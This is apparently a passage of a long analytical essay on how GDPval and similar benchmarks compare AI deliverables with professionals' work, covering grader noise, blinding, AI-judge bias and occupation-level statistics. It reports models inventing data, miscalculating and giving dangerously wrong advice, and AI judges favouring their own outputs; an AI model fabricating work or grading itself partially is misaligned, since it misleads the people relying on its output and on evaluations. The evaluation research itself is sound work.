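A grader can judge a deliverable only against the brief, the files and general professional knowledge, so the AI scores higher when the brief and files omit a fact the professional relied on. Suppose the accountant knows that her client puts family holidays on the company card but forgets to mention it in the brief. The AI books the holidays as business travel, while she records them as the owner's private spending. A grader who has never met the client sees two tidy sets of accounts, and may even mark hers down for an adjustment that nothing in the file explains.

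Leaving a necessary fact out of the brief may do less damage in a comparison than elsewhere, because the grader can also see the human version. Seeing the adjustment there could prompt the grader to check the August charges and realise what the AI missed. GDPval's reviewers also tried to catch briefs that lacked necessary facts, so such briefs are probably rare.

The reference deliverable, by contrast, lowers the AI's score. The author started from a piece of past work and wrote the brief around it, so the human deliverable fits the instructions almost automatically. The golf club's concierge also knows what "professionally branded" looks like there, whereas the AI has only the brief. This should hurt the AI most on following instructions, the most common reason graders gave for preferring the human's work. The graders' reason doesn't prove this bias, because models do ignore instructions.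 But a second professional working from the brief alone would miss some instructions too, and GDPval doesn't include one for comparison.

Comparing the task author's work with another professional's would show how large the author's advantage is. If the task were to draft a lease, for example, another lawyer could draft one from the same brief, and graders could compare the two unlabelled. If outsiders' work won only 40% of such comparisons, with no ties, an AI that also won 40% against the task authors' work would be doing as well as a qualified outsider, even though it was ten points below OpenAI's parity line of 50%.

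It is unclear whether authorship helps or hurts the AI overall in grading. The two effects probably vary by occupation, since a bookkeeping task depends more on unstated facts about a client than a film-editing task does.

### How often graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict $H$ as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. The agreement between two graders of the same deliverable is

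$$A = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,1 - |H_1 - H_2|\,\bigr].$$

Each pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0.5 if only one votes tie, and 0 if one votes win and the other votes loss. If three graders vote win, tie and loss, the three pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.33. The team averages the pair scores for each deliverable and then averages across deliverables.

Human graders agreed with one another 70.8% of the time by this measure, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. The automated grader falls further short of the human graders than the five-point gap suggests, because two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Agreement among human graders was 20.8 points above that baseline, and the automated grader's agreement with them was 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much.

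Agreement was highest for the weakest models. The team attributes this to how easily graders can tell poor work from a professional's, but part of the pattern arises because chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%. Two graders who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 0.875² + 0.125² = 78% of cases.

### What noise does to a win rate

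To see how disagreement affects the score, assume that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.71,$$

which gives an error rate of about 0.18. If the AI deserves to win a share $w$ of comparisons, its measured win rate is

$$w(1-e) + (1-w)e \;=\; e + (1-2e)\,w .$$

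A true win rate of 0.30 is then measured as 0.37, and a true rate of 0.85 as 0.73. A rate of 0.50 does not change. Noise therefore moves the other scores towards parity, here by about a third of their distance from it.

Hiring more graders wouldn't fix this. The headline figure averages individual votes, so adding votes would make it more precise without moving it. Taking the majority verdict of three graders would help, because the verdict is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. The error rate would fall to about 0.08, and the two scores would be measured as 0.33 and 0.79.

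Grading noise also hides part of the bias from task selection. In the earlier example, an AI whose true score across the whole job was 0.50 scored 0.61 because task authors favoured easily specified work. Noisy graders would lower that 0.61 to 0.57, so the bias would appear to be seven points instead of eleven. For any model above parity, this kind of selection raises the measured score while grading noise lowers it.

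The simple model can't be quite right, because it allows only scores between 18% and 82%. GPT-4o's 12.5% is below that range and GPT-5.5's reported 84.9% is above it, although GPT-5.5's score includes ties. Graders probably make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is obviously better, so scores near the extremes need less correction than the formula implies.

Graders can disagree because their preferences differ, without either being wrong. Suppose 70% of property lawyers prefer the AI's lease because it is short, and 30% prefer the human's because it covers more. Two lawyers chosen at random would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The AI's uncorrected win rate of 70% is the right one. Treating the disagreement as error would give $e = 0.3$ and a "corrected" win rate of 100%, which would ignore the 30% who prefer the human's lease.

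Researchers could separate careless or uncertain grading from differences in taste by giving graders the same pair again some months later. A grader who reverses the verdict was probably uncertain or careless, while two graders who each stand by opposite verdicts probably have different tastes. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such repeat. GDPval's figures probably understate how far models are from parity, but without a repeat there is no good basis for correcting them.

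### Why models lost, and how badly

The team grouped graders' written justifications by the main reason for each loss. For Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the most common reason was not following the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to deliver promised files, ignored the data supplied, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, though every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

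These counts probably understate inaccuracy. A grader will notice a missing file at once but can miss a wrong formula in a spreadsheet, even with an hour to look. Each loss also gets only one label, so a badly formatted report with a wrong total may be counted only under formatting.

The team then asked other experts how serious a sample of GPT-5's losses were. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or advising fraud. Another 26% or so were "bad", or unfit for use. In 23%, the new expert disagreed and thought GPT-5's work was better. The remaining 48% or so were for work that was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

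The 23% is close to what we would expect from the agreement figure. If two graders give opposite verdicts in 29% of comparisons, then in half of those, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first grader votes against the AI and the second votes for it. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a second grader would favor it in about 24% of those losses (14.5 divided by 61).

Multiplying the severity figures by that 61% suggests that 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use or worse, and that about one in 55 was catastrophic. Both estimates are rough because the experts didn't rate the deliverables that won, which could also contain serious errors. They didn't rate the professionals' work either, so we don't know whether one in 55 is worse than the human rate.

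A win rate doesn't measure how serious a mistake is, because a dull summary and a wrong diagnosis each count as one loss. If one unchecked deliverable in 55 caused $20,000 in damage, the expected damage would be about $364 per task, slightly more than the $361 of professional time that the AI could save. Two models could both win 85% of comparisons, with one losing the rest through bland writing and the other through invented dosages, and a hospital would want only the first. GDPval acknowledges that its estimates of cost savings leave out catastrophic mistakes.

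### Polish and substance

In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons and GPT-5 about 39%. Graders evidently gave a lot of weight to appearance, because GPT-5 was more accurate and better at following instructions, while Claude excelled at layout and design. Claude also led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 led on plain text, where there is little layout to judge. Plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, though, so layout may not be the only reason for this difference.

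Graders had good reason to consider formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Most clients would send such files back. General instructions to check the layout eliminated the squares and reduced the PowerPoint figure to 64%, which helps explain the five-point rise in GPT-5's win rate. The improvement was real, but readers who see a higher GDPval score are likely to assume it reflects better analysis rather than better formatting.

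Hua and colleagues warn that expert graders can reward work that seems fluent and complete unless the scoring rules make them check whether it used the right sources and gave the next person what they need. OpenAI quotes a judge who praised a GPT-5.2 deliverable for its "surprisingly well designed layout" while noting minor errors still to correct. OpenAI chose that remark for an advertisement, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

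Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test that scores these qualities separately, partly to expose work that looks polished but is wrong. A checklist covers correctness, and AI judges compare pairs of deliverables for analysis and for presentation. At launch in June, Claude Fable 5 led on the checklist and on analysis, but it met every checklist item on only 3% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 shared the lead on presentation. These two models inspected images of their own work an average of 21 and 12 times per task, compared with about 0.1 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which often submitted files without ever viewing them. A model can thus make its work look much better by inspecting images of it, a habit that has little to do with analysis.

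There is also evidence that comparisons reward substance. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that model rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy where correct answers are available. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the legal AI company Harvey found that invented facts were a primary factor when experts chose between two otherwise thorough responses. So polish probably distorts the ranking of models less than their win rates against humans. Polish should matter most where the content is slow to check, as in a long financial model.

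Length may also distract graders. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first or last among the known biases of AI judges. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis for GDPval's human graders. In its improved instructions, OpenAI told GPT-5 to avoid excess words, which suggests its researchers didn't expect experts to reward padding.

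### When an AI does the grading

OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with human graders less often when it judged the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own responses.

The automated grader also changes which tasks count. The team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. For example, it has no internet access and struggles with sounds other than speech. Three of the 12 were software developers' tasks that need programming languages other than Python, which leaves only two tasks for that occupation.

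Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may deserve the high rating the model gives it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this in a medical test by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have been responding mostly to the answers themselves.

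The size of the bias varies widely between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to remove the bias, found that it ranged from −38% to +90% on a single set of questions. No standard correction would work across that range, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates a separate one for each family, using a panel in which judges never score their own answers.

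Using several judges is a simpler remedy. Artificial Analysis sends each comparison in GDPval-AA to one of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so one judge's favouritism affects only about a third of the verdicts. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives some reassurance that the judges don't strongly favour their own companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) are within the margin of error, and neither company has a model on the panel. OpenAI does have a model on the panel, but none of its models are in the top 15.

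A panel of AI judges can't remove a bias that all its members share. If AI judges generally prefer the way AI writes, a human's deliverable is at a disadvantage with all of them. GDPval-AA avoids this problem because it compares models only with each other. The problem would matter for GPT-5.5's 84.9% if a model did the grading, but OpenAI did not make clear in its announcement whether one did.

### What a checklist changes

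Polish has less influence on grades when graders use a checklist, because the items usually have yes-or-no answers. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier evidence that self-preference persists even with fully objective checklists, and concludes that better wording is not an effective way to control it.

A checklist gives credit only for what its author thought to list, but the author can include items that the brief never mentions. In AA-Briefcase, some items depend on requirements hidden across emails and company documents. The stronger models, which passed at least 30% of items overall, passed about 55% of the items that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. The median GDPval task has a single reference file, so GDPval rarely tests that kind of searching.

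One legal test adds a check that can catch errors the task author didn't foresee. Artificial Analysis runs the test on 120 private tasks from Harvey, each with 44 to 90 checklist items. A separate AI model then searches the whole deliverable for statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another model tries to rebut each objection. If a serious objection stands, the task scores zero, however many checklist items the deliverable satisfied. The check doesn't cover the law itself, so a memo that quoted the client's documents accurately but misstated a statute could still pass.

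GDPval could adopt the idea with little extra work. Its graders already read both deliverables, so they could mark each one as usable, unfit or dangerous before ranking them. The results would show how often the AI's work is dangerous and, for the first time, how often the professional's work is.

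## Whether graders recognise AI work and how that affects their votes

GDPval's graders were only partly blinded to which deliverable came from the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI left the deliverables unlabelled and removed model names from the file names, but they did not alter style or content. They concede in a footnote that experts may still have been able to recognise the AI's work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

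Graders may have had other clues, such as the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs, which a grader could learn to recognise after a few files. They could also have recognised the human deliverable if they saw it more than once. The team timed graders on their first comparison for each task, which implies that some graders judged the same task again. If the same human PDF appeared each time beside a different AI one, a grader could identify it without knowing anything about AI style.

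OpenAI does not report asking graders to guess who made each deliverable, and nobody seems to have asked this in a later version of the test. The best evidence on how often graders recognised the AI's work therefore comes from other research.

### How often people recognise AI work

Most people are bad at recognising AI work. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy was 58% for application statements and academic writing. This was a strict standard, however, because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of readers, which was often very small. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course recognised 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements, but two readers are too few to establish much.

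People who often use AI for writing can be much better at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had nine freelancers read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four who didn't use AI for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. The five who often wrote with AI caught 92.7% and mistook only 3.3% of the human ones. This probably overstates the ability of frequent users in general, because the team found one person who did very well and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. One of the five later caught only 16.7% of articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model.

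Professionals have had mixed results recognising AI work in their own fields. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, gave eight urologists 60 abstracts describing 15 published studies, with the original abstract for each study and one each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and mistook 37.6% of the human ones for AI. They recognised GPT-5.5's abstracts more often than Claude's (56.8% against 40.0%), and those who felt confident were no more likely to be right.

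Four physicists in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) correctly identified 79% of the AI-written research proposals and 72% of the human ones. The best AI reviewers got all 32 right, so an automated grader may recognise AI work more reliably than a human does. In *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), only three of 16 software experts recognised that a specification for a programming interface was AI-written. Several of the others thought it was consistent because an experienced human had written it.

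Graders can also recognise nearly all AI answers when the source is hidden. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three doctors compare answers from physicians and from ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, to 70 real questions about medication. The researchers first removed phrases in which the chatbot identified itself. The doctors still recognised between 98.6% and 100% of its answers, perhaps partly because its median answer was 186 words long and the physicians' was 77.

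### What a label does to the same work

Recognising AI work biases a win rate only if it changes how graders vote. Researchers test this by telling people that a piece of work came from a human or an AI, regardless of its real source.

The experiment closest to GDPval is about legal drafting. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, showed 75 Czech lawyers and law students two short acknowledgements of debt. Humans had written both, but one was labelled AI-written and the other human-written, and the labels were swapped for about half the participants. The documents averaged 4.69 out of 5 for correctness when labelled human and 4.21 when labelled AI. Thirty-five participants gave the document labelled human a higher correctness score, 7 gave the one labelled AI a higher score, and 33 scored them equally.

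If a tie counts as half a win, the AI label lowered a document's win rate from about 50% to 31%. For the 33 practising lawyers alone, the rate was 36%. The survey dates from early 2024, and lawyers who have since seen better AI drafts may react less strongly.

In a larger experiment, Haverals and Martin (*The human-authorship halo*, 2025) asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other was by GPT-4.

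| Labels shown | People choosing the AI's passage | AI judges choosing the AI's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Among human judges, true labels lowered the AI's score by 7.5 points and reversed labels raised it by 6.2. The effect on the 13 AI judges was two and a half times as large. Without labels, the AI judges favoured neither source, so even if they could have worked out which work was the AI's, they don't seem to have acted on it unprompted.

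In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that authorship labels had no reliable effect on how 254 readers rated very short stories for creativity, enjoyment or originality. But the readers thought the stories labelled human had taken far longer to write, so a professional who values visible effort might still react to a label.

### From recognition to a win rate

Suppose an AI deserves to win 55% of comparisons, graders recognise 60% of its deliverables, and recognition lowers its chance of winning by 10 points. The measured win rate is then

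$$0.55 - 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.49,$$

so a model that is ahead of the professionals appears to be slightly behind. The sign reverses if graders favour AI style. If recognition raises the chance of a win by 10 points, perhaps because graders trust an AI's arithmetic, the same 55% reads as 61%. (A grader who prefers a tidy layout without caring who made it is showing a preference for polish, which better blinding would not remove.)

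This calculation leaves out mistaken suspicions. A grader who takes the human's deliverable for AI will mark that one down instead, which helps the AI. Let $w$ be the true win rate, $h$ the share of AI deliverables that graders take for AI, $f$ the share of human deliverables that they take for AI, and $d$ the cost of being suspected. If the costs simply add up, then

$$\text{measured win rate} = w - d\,(h - f).$$

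If a grader always picks one of the two deliverables as the AI's and is right 60% of the time, then $h$ is 0.6, $f$ is 0.4, and the true 55% is measured as 53%. A 60% recognition rate distorts the result much less when false alarms are this common.

The next table applies the formula to the detection results, assuming a 10-point penalty for suspicion. It also includes a study of messages to patients, which *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises.

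| Material | Readers | AI work taken for AI | Human work taken for AI | Change in AI's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 5 frequent AI users | 92.7% | 3.3% | −8.9 points |
| Articles | 4 others | 56.7% | 52% | −0.5 points |
| Physics proposals | 4 physicists | 79% | 28% | −5.1 points |
| Messages to patients | 49 healthcare workers | 73% | 50% | −2.3 points |
| Urology abstracts | 8 urologists | 49.3% | 37.6% | −1.2 points |

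The label experiments suggest that 10 points is a reasonable guess for $d$. When graders believe a label, $h$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, so the whole shift equals $d$. This makes $d$ about 7 points for the literary passages, 19 for the legal documents, and close to zero for the short stories. A suspicion should usually matter less than a label, because graders can't be sure of it. On the other hand, GDPval's graders saw the deliverables side by side, which probably makes the AI's easier to pick out.

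Bias of this size matters most when a model is close to parity. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons in 2025. If graders recognising its work lowered that figure by three points, that alone kept it below OpenAI's parity line. GPT-5.5's reported 84.9% is so far above the line that no effect in the table could change which side it falls on.

Recognition could also distort the ranking of models, since some are easier to spot. The urologists recognised GPT-5.5 more often than Claude by 16.8 points. If recognition lowered a response's score by 10 points, that difference would give Claude an advantage of 1.7 points. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by almost nine points. If the difference in recognition was similar then, recognition would have had to lower scores by about 50 points to produce that lead, so most of it must have had other causes.

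### Where experts prefer unlabelled AI work

Some experts often prefer AI work when they aren't told its source. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 US contract law professors wrote questions that students might ask, answered questions from colleagues, and judged 2,918 pairs of unlabelled answers. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. All 16 favoured the AI overall, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. They flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI's.

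Salinas and colleagues gave the models a target length based on the professors' answers and standardised the formatting. Differences in length, tone, clarity and similar features explained only part of the AI's lead. The main article doesn't mention asking the professors who they thought had written each answer, so they may have recognised many of the AI's. If so, any penalty they gave AI answers was too small to stop the AI from winning easily. Salinas and colleagues had asked the professors to write each answer in no more than about three minutes, without research, which makes them easier to beat than a GDPval professional submitting a day's work.

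In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated AI and human replies to letters in a newspaper advice column. They scored the AI's replies higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and found no reliable difference in scientific quality. According to Ramos, the clinicians couldn't tell which replies were the AI's, so recognition is unlikely to have influenced these ratings much.

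The three doctors who recognised nearly all of ChatGPT's answers preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. Accuracy could explain this preference, since they found factual errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers and in 6% to 17% of the physicians'. But they may have looked harder for errors once they knew the source, so these results cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of prejudice.

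### Whether text-heavy tasks make recognition easier

Nobody seems to have tested whether graders recognise AI more easily in self-contained or text-heavy tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a GDPval win rate of 14% on plain text, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides. For recognition alone to explain this gap, it would have to lower the plain-text win rate by more than 30 points, a larger effect than in any of the label experiments above.

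The evidence is mixed on whether AI work is easier to recognise in plain text than in other formats. Frequent AI users relied most on wording as a clue, and plain text has no layout to distract graders from it. But the studies in Ramos's review found AI text harder to identify than AI images or voices. Slides aren't necessarily easier to identify than text, since the students in *AI-Generated Slides* (2026) couldn't reliably tell AI slides from human ones.

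A self-contained brief could make AI work harder to recognise, because it gives the AI the same facts the human has and so makes the two versions look more alike. If the concierge's brief left out how the golf club likes its documents to look, only the human's PDF would match that style, and the grader might guess why.

### Checking the blinding

The quickest check is to ask graders which deliverable they think the AI made, which adds about a minute to a comparison that takes over an hour. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes a test in which 32 clinicians each see five pairs of case reports and say which report is AI-generated and which they prefer. The researchers count the clinicians who are right about at most three of the five pairs. This is a weak measure, because a clinician who recognises 70% of AI reports would still have a 47% chance of getting three or fewer right. Pooling all 160 guesses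 would be more informative.

In medical trials, researchers summarise such guesses in a blinding index. One common version subtracts the share of wrong guesses from the share of right ones, so random guessing gives 0 and perfect recognition gives 1. For the urologists, the index is about −0.01 for AI abstracts and 0.25 for human ones. The average of the two, 0.12, equals $h - f$ in the formula above, so readers could use a test's published index to estimate the bias for any value of $d$ they find plausible.

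Graders' guesses about which work is AI are hard to interpret because people tend to attribute work they dislike to AI. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen (2026) found that among 11,123 people judging pictures, liking a picture was correlated with believing a person made it. The students judging slides also associated poor quality with AI. A grader who votes for the human's report and identifies the other as AI may have recognised it, or may have guessed AI only because they thought the report was worse.

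A separate panel that guesses without voting would avoid some of this problem. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a grader's first comparison on a task costs $86 on average, so one guess for each of the 220 tasks would cost at most about $19,000. Graders who also vote should guess only after their last comparison, because the question makes people more suspicious. In one small study that Ramos cites, participants were right about their conversation partner 85% of the time when they knew it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time when they didn't.

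Rewriting both deliverables in one style would remove many of the clues to which one is the AI's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) does something similar for an AI judge of GDPval tasks, by extracting the content of each file, masking identities and balancing the order. But style is often part of the job. A concierge's PDF, for example, is supposed to look professionally branded. A rewrite could also correct the human's mistakes or add new ones. Rewriting only the AI's version might not help, because the frequent AI users, as a group, still recognised paraphrased articles as AI-written.

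Showing some graders true labels and others reversed ones would measure the bias directly. If knowing the source lowers the AI's win rate from 50% to 40%, reversing the labels would raise it to 60%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 94 comparisons with each set of labels, or 188 in total, which would cost roughly $16,000 at $86 each. However, OpenAI would have to deceive its own graders, and the deception would fail whenever Grok's output included its name.

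## Why results differ between occupations

Results in the original GDPval paper vary widely between occupations. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in that paper, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons overall, but 81% of those on rental clerks' tasks and 2% of those on audio and video technicians' tasks. Each occupation's figure is based on only five tasks, so much of the spread could be due to luck rather than to how easily AI could do each job. Tests by other authors also give very different scores for the same profession.

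### Results by occupation, sector, format and length

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* gives Claude Opus 4.1's highest and lowest win rates, ties included.

| Occupation | Sector | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counter and rental clerks | Real estate | 81% |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | Manufacturing | 76% |
| Industrial engineers | Manufacturing | 17% |
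| Film and video editors | Information | 17% |
| Audio and video technicians | Information | 2% |

Across models, Gizmodo also puts sales managers and software developers among the stronger occupations, and pharmacists and financial managers among the weaker ones.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models were near parity in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, but that every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives a more generous reading of the same results, placing Opus 4.1 very close to human performance in nearly all sectors. A sector average can hide large differences between occupations, as the two manufacturing occupations in the table show. In the information sector, the three occupations missing from the table would have had to average 73% to bring the sector up to 47.6%.

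Results also varied by file format. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.1 won or tied 14% of comparisons on plain text, 45% on Excel files and 50% on a mixed category of "other" formats. GPT-5 won or tied 22%, 36% and 49%, respectively. Win rates were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

OpenAI does not seem to have published an occupation breakdown for any newer model. The 2026 poster by Patwardhan and colleagues gives the top model's overall figure of 74% but no figures by occupation. The old ordering is probably a poor guide by now. If GPT-5.5's reported 84.9% is an average over the same 44 occupations, at most 13 of them can still be below 50%, even if the model never loses in the rest.

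### Ability, task choice and file format

The simplest explanation is that AI was better at clerks' work than at editing film. This is surely part of the reason, since agents also did badly at video and animation on the Remote Labor Index.

The choice of tasks could produce the same pattern. Much of a rental clerk's work is talking to customers, which GDPval excludes, so the task authors had to write about the paperwork. An 81% win rate on that paperwork is little evidence of how well AI would serve customers. The clerks' own work on these tasks may also be weaker. A clerk who rarely writes formal documents is easier to beat at writing one than a film editor is at editing film, so the AI's win rate could be higher for clerks even if its own work were equally good in both occupations.

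Claude Opus 4.1 could not directly hear recordings or watch clips, which would put it at a severe disadvantage on many technicians' tasks, even when the edit was simple. However, its averages by format were all between 45% and 50% outside plain text. Differences in format can therefore explain a gap of about 36 points between an occupation that submits plain text and one that doesn't, but rental clerks and film editors were 64 points apart. Better results on other files in the "other" category might still mask very poor results on video.

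These explanations are hard to separate in GDPval because they overlap. Film editing needs video files and may take longer than filling in a rental form, so a low AI score on editing tasks could reflect the skill, the format or the length. The 220 tasks are spread over 44 occupations, which leaves too few in each to compare, for example, short video tasks with long ones.

### How much five tasks can tell us

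Chance alone could produce a surprisingly large part of the spread. Tasks within an occupation vary in how well the AI does on them, and the standard deviation measures how far a typical task is from the occupation's average. Suppose it is 0.35, on a scale where 0 means the AI loses every comparison on a task and 1 means it wins them all. The 95% interval around an average of $n$ tasks is then

$$\pm\, t_{n-1} \times \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

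The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is larger for small samples, because the spread has to come from the same few tasks as the average. For five tasks it is 2.78, and for thirty it is 2.05, so

$$2.78 \times \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.43, \qquad 2.05 \times \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.13 .$$

An occupation that scores 50% on five tasks could thus have a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. Even if we knew that the standard deviation was 0.35, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the interval would still be very wide, at ±0.31. Using all thirty tasks would make the figures much more useful, but the published human-graded results cover only the gold subset.

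If Claude Opus 4.1's true win rate were 47.6% in every occupation, the results would still vary by chance, depending on which five tasks represented each one. Across 44 occupations, the highest rate would typically be about 82% and the lowest about 13%. The actual rates ranged from 17% to 81%, apart from 2% for audio and video technicians. The technicians' result is the only one in the table that clearly falls outside the range expected from chance, and Claude's trouble with audio and video files offers an obvious explanation.

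This depends on the assumed 0.35. At 0.24, chance would typically produce a range of only 24% to 71%, and all five occupations in the table would fall outside it. The pattern also looks less random than the calculation implies, since the top two occupations are both clerks and two of the bottom three work with video or sound. There are probably real differences between occupations, but a gap of 20 or 30 points between any two is weak evidence that those two really differ.

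Low win rates for every model in an occupation are only weak evidence that the occupation as a whole is harder for models, because all the models attempted the same five tasks and were compared with the same five human deliverables. If those five tasks happened to be unusually hard, every model would do badly on them.

Newer models show similar swings on JobBench, whose main set has 65 tasks for 35 occupations, an average of fewer than two each. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scores 38.9% overall and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 36.7%, but for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, GPT-5.4 scores 19% and Opus 4.6 scores 51%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 27.7% overall but zero in this occupation. These results come from too few tasks to be a sound basis for choosing a bookkeeping system.

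### Why nine comparisons don't count as nine tasks

OpenAI's graders made nine comparisons per task for each model, or 45 per occupation. These comparisons aren't independent. If they were, the interval for an occupation would be about ±0.15. The nine comparisons on the Hawaiian golf club's reservation guide mostly measure how well the model did on that guide, so we can't use them to predict how it would do on a concierge's restaurant list or travel plan.

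Grading each task more times would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only five tasks. If the overall win rate is near 50% and the verdicts on each task are otherwise independent, a thousand comparisons per task would shrink the interval only from ±0.43 to about ±0.41. The technicians' 2% is about one win or tie in 45 comparisons, but those comparisons involve only five pieces of human work, so the result is less conclusive than the number of comparisons suggests.

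Repeated attempts at the same task can add little information beyond the first. In Surge AI's tax test, one case involved a client selling her condo. GPT-6 Astra missed the crucial deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 found it in all five.

Tasks by the same author overlap in a similar way, since one person supplies both the brief and the human deliverable. Task writers also drew up scoring rubrics for their occupations, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). An author with an unusual niche or a weak eye for layout can therefore affect every comparison on their tasks. If $m$ is the number of tasks per author and $\rho$ is the share of the variation between tasks that comes from differences between authors, then $n$ tasks are worth about

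$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five authors writing six tasks each, and $\rho$ at an assumed 0.3, thirty tasks are worth only 12. The interval for the full set then widens from ±0.13 to ±0.22. OpenAI tried to limit this problem by recruiting, for instance, lawyers from different practice areas and from firms of different sizes. That should lower $\rho$, but five published tasks can't represent many practice areas.

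### Accounting with different tasks

The other way to study the effect of task choice is to hold the occupation fixed and change the tasks. Mercor has published two very different results for accounting.

In Barton's study, junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified month-end tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. The accountants' accuracy ranged from zero to about 90%. Though junior, all 12 held a US accounting licence, and they averaged five and a half years' experience. Each task required them to find figures in a company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, while Claude took under ten minutes each time.

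The task authors strongly influenced this result. They originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, adding easily missed requirements that built on one another, so a single overlooked number could ruin an answer. They expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. One author said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". Barton also points out that the tasks ended up testing what AI does best, such as following detailed instructions, and not skills like client communication.

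Claude's perfect score covers 20 attempts but only four tasks. A model that could do 47% of such tasks perfectly would get a perfect score on all four about 5% of the time.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger test that the simplified tasks came from. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, created ten fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The briefs are short and usually don't name the files or explain the method, and the model has to find an average of 7.5 relevant files itself. An AI judge then marks the answer against about 14 yes-or-no criteria.

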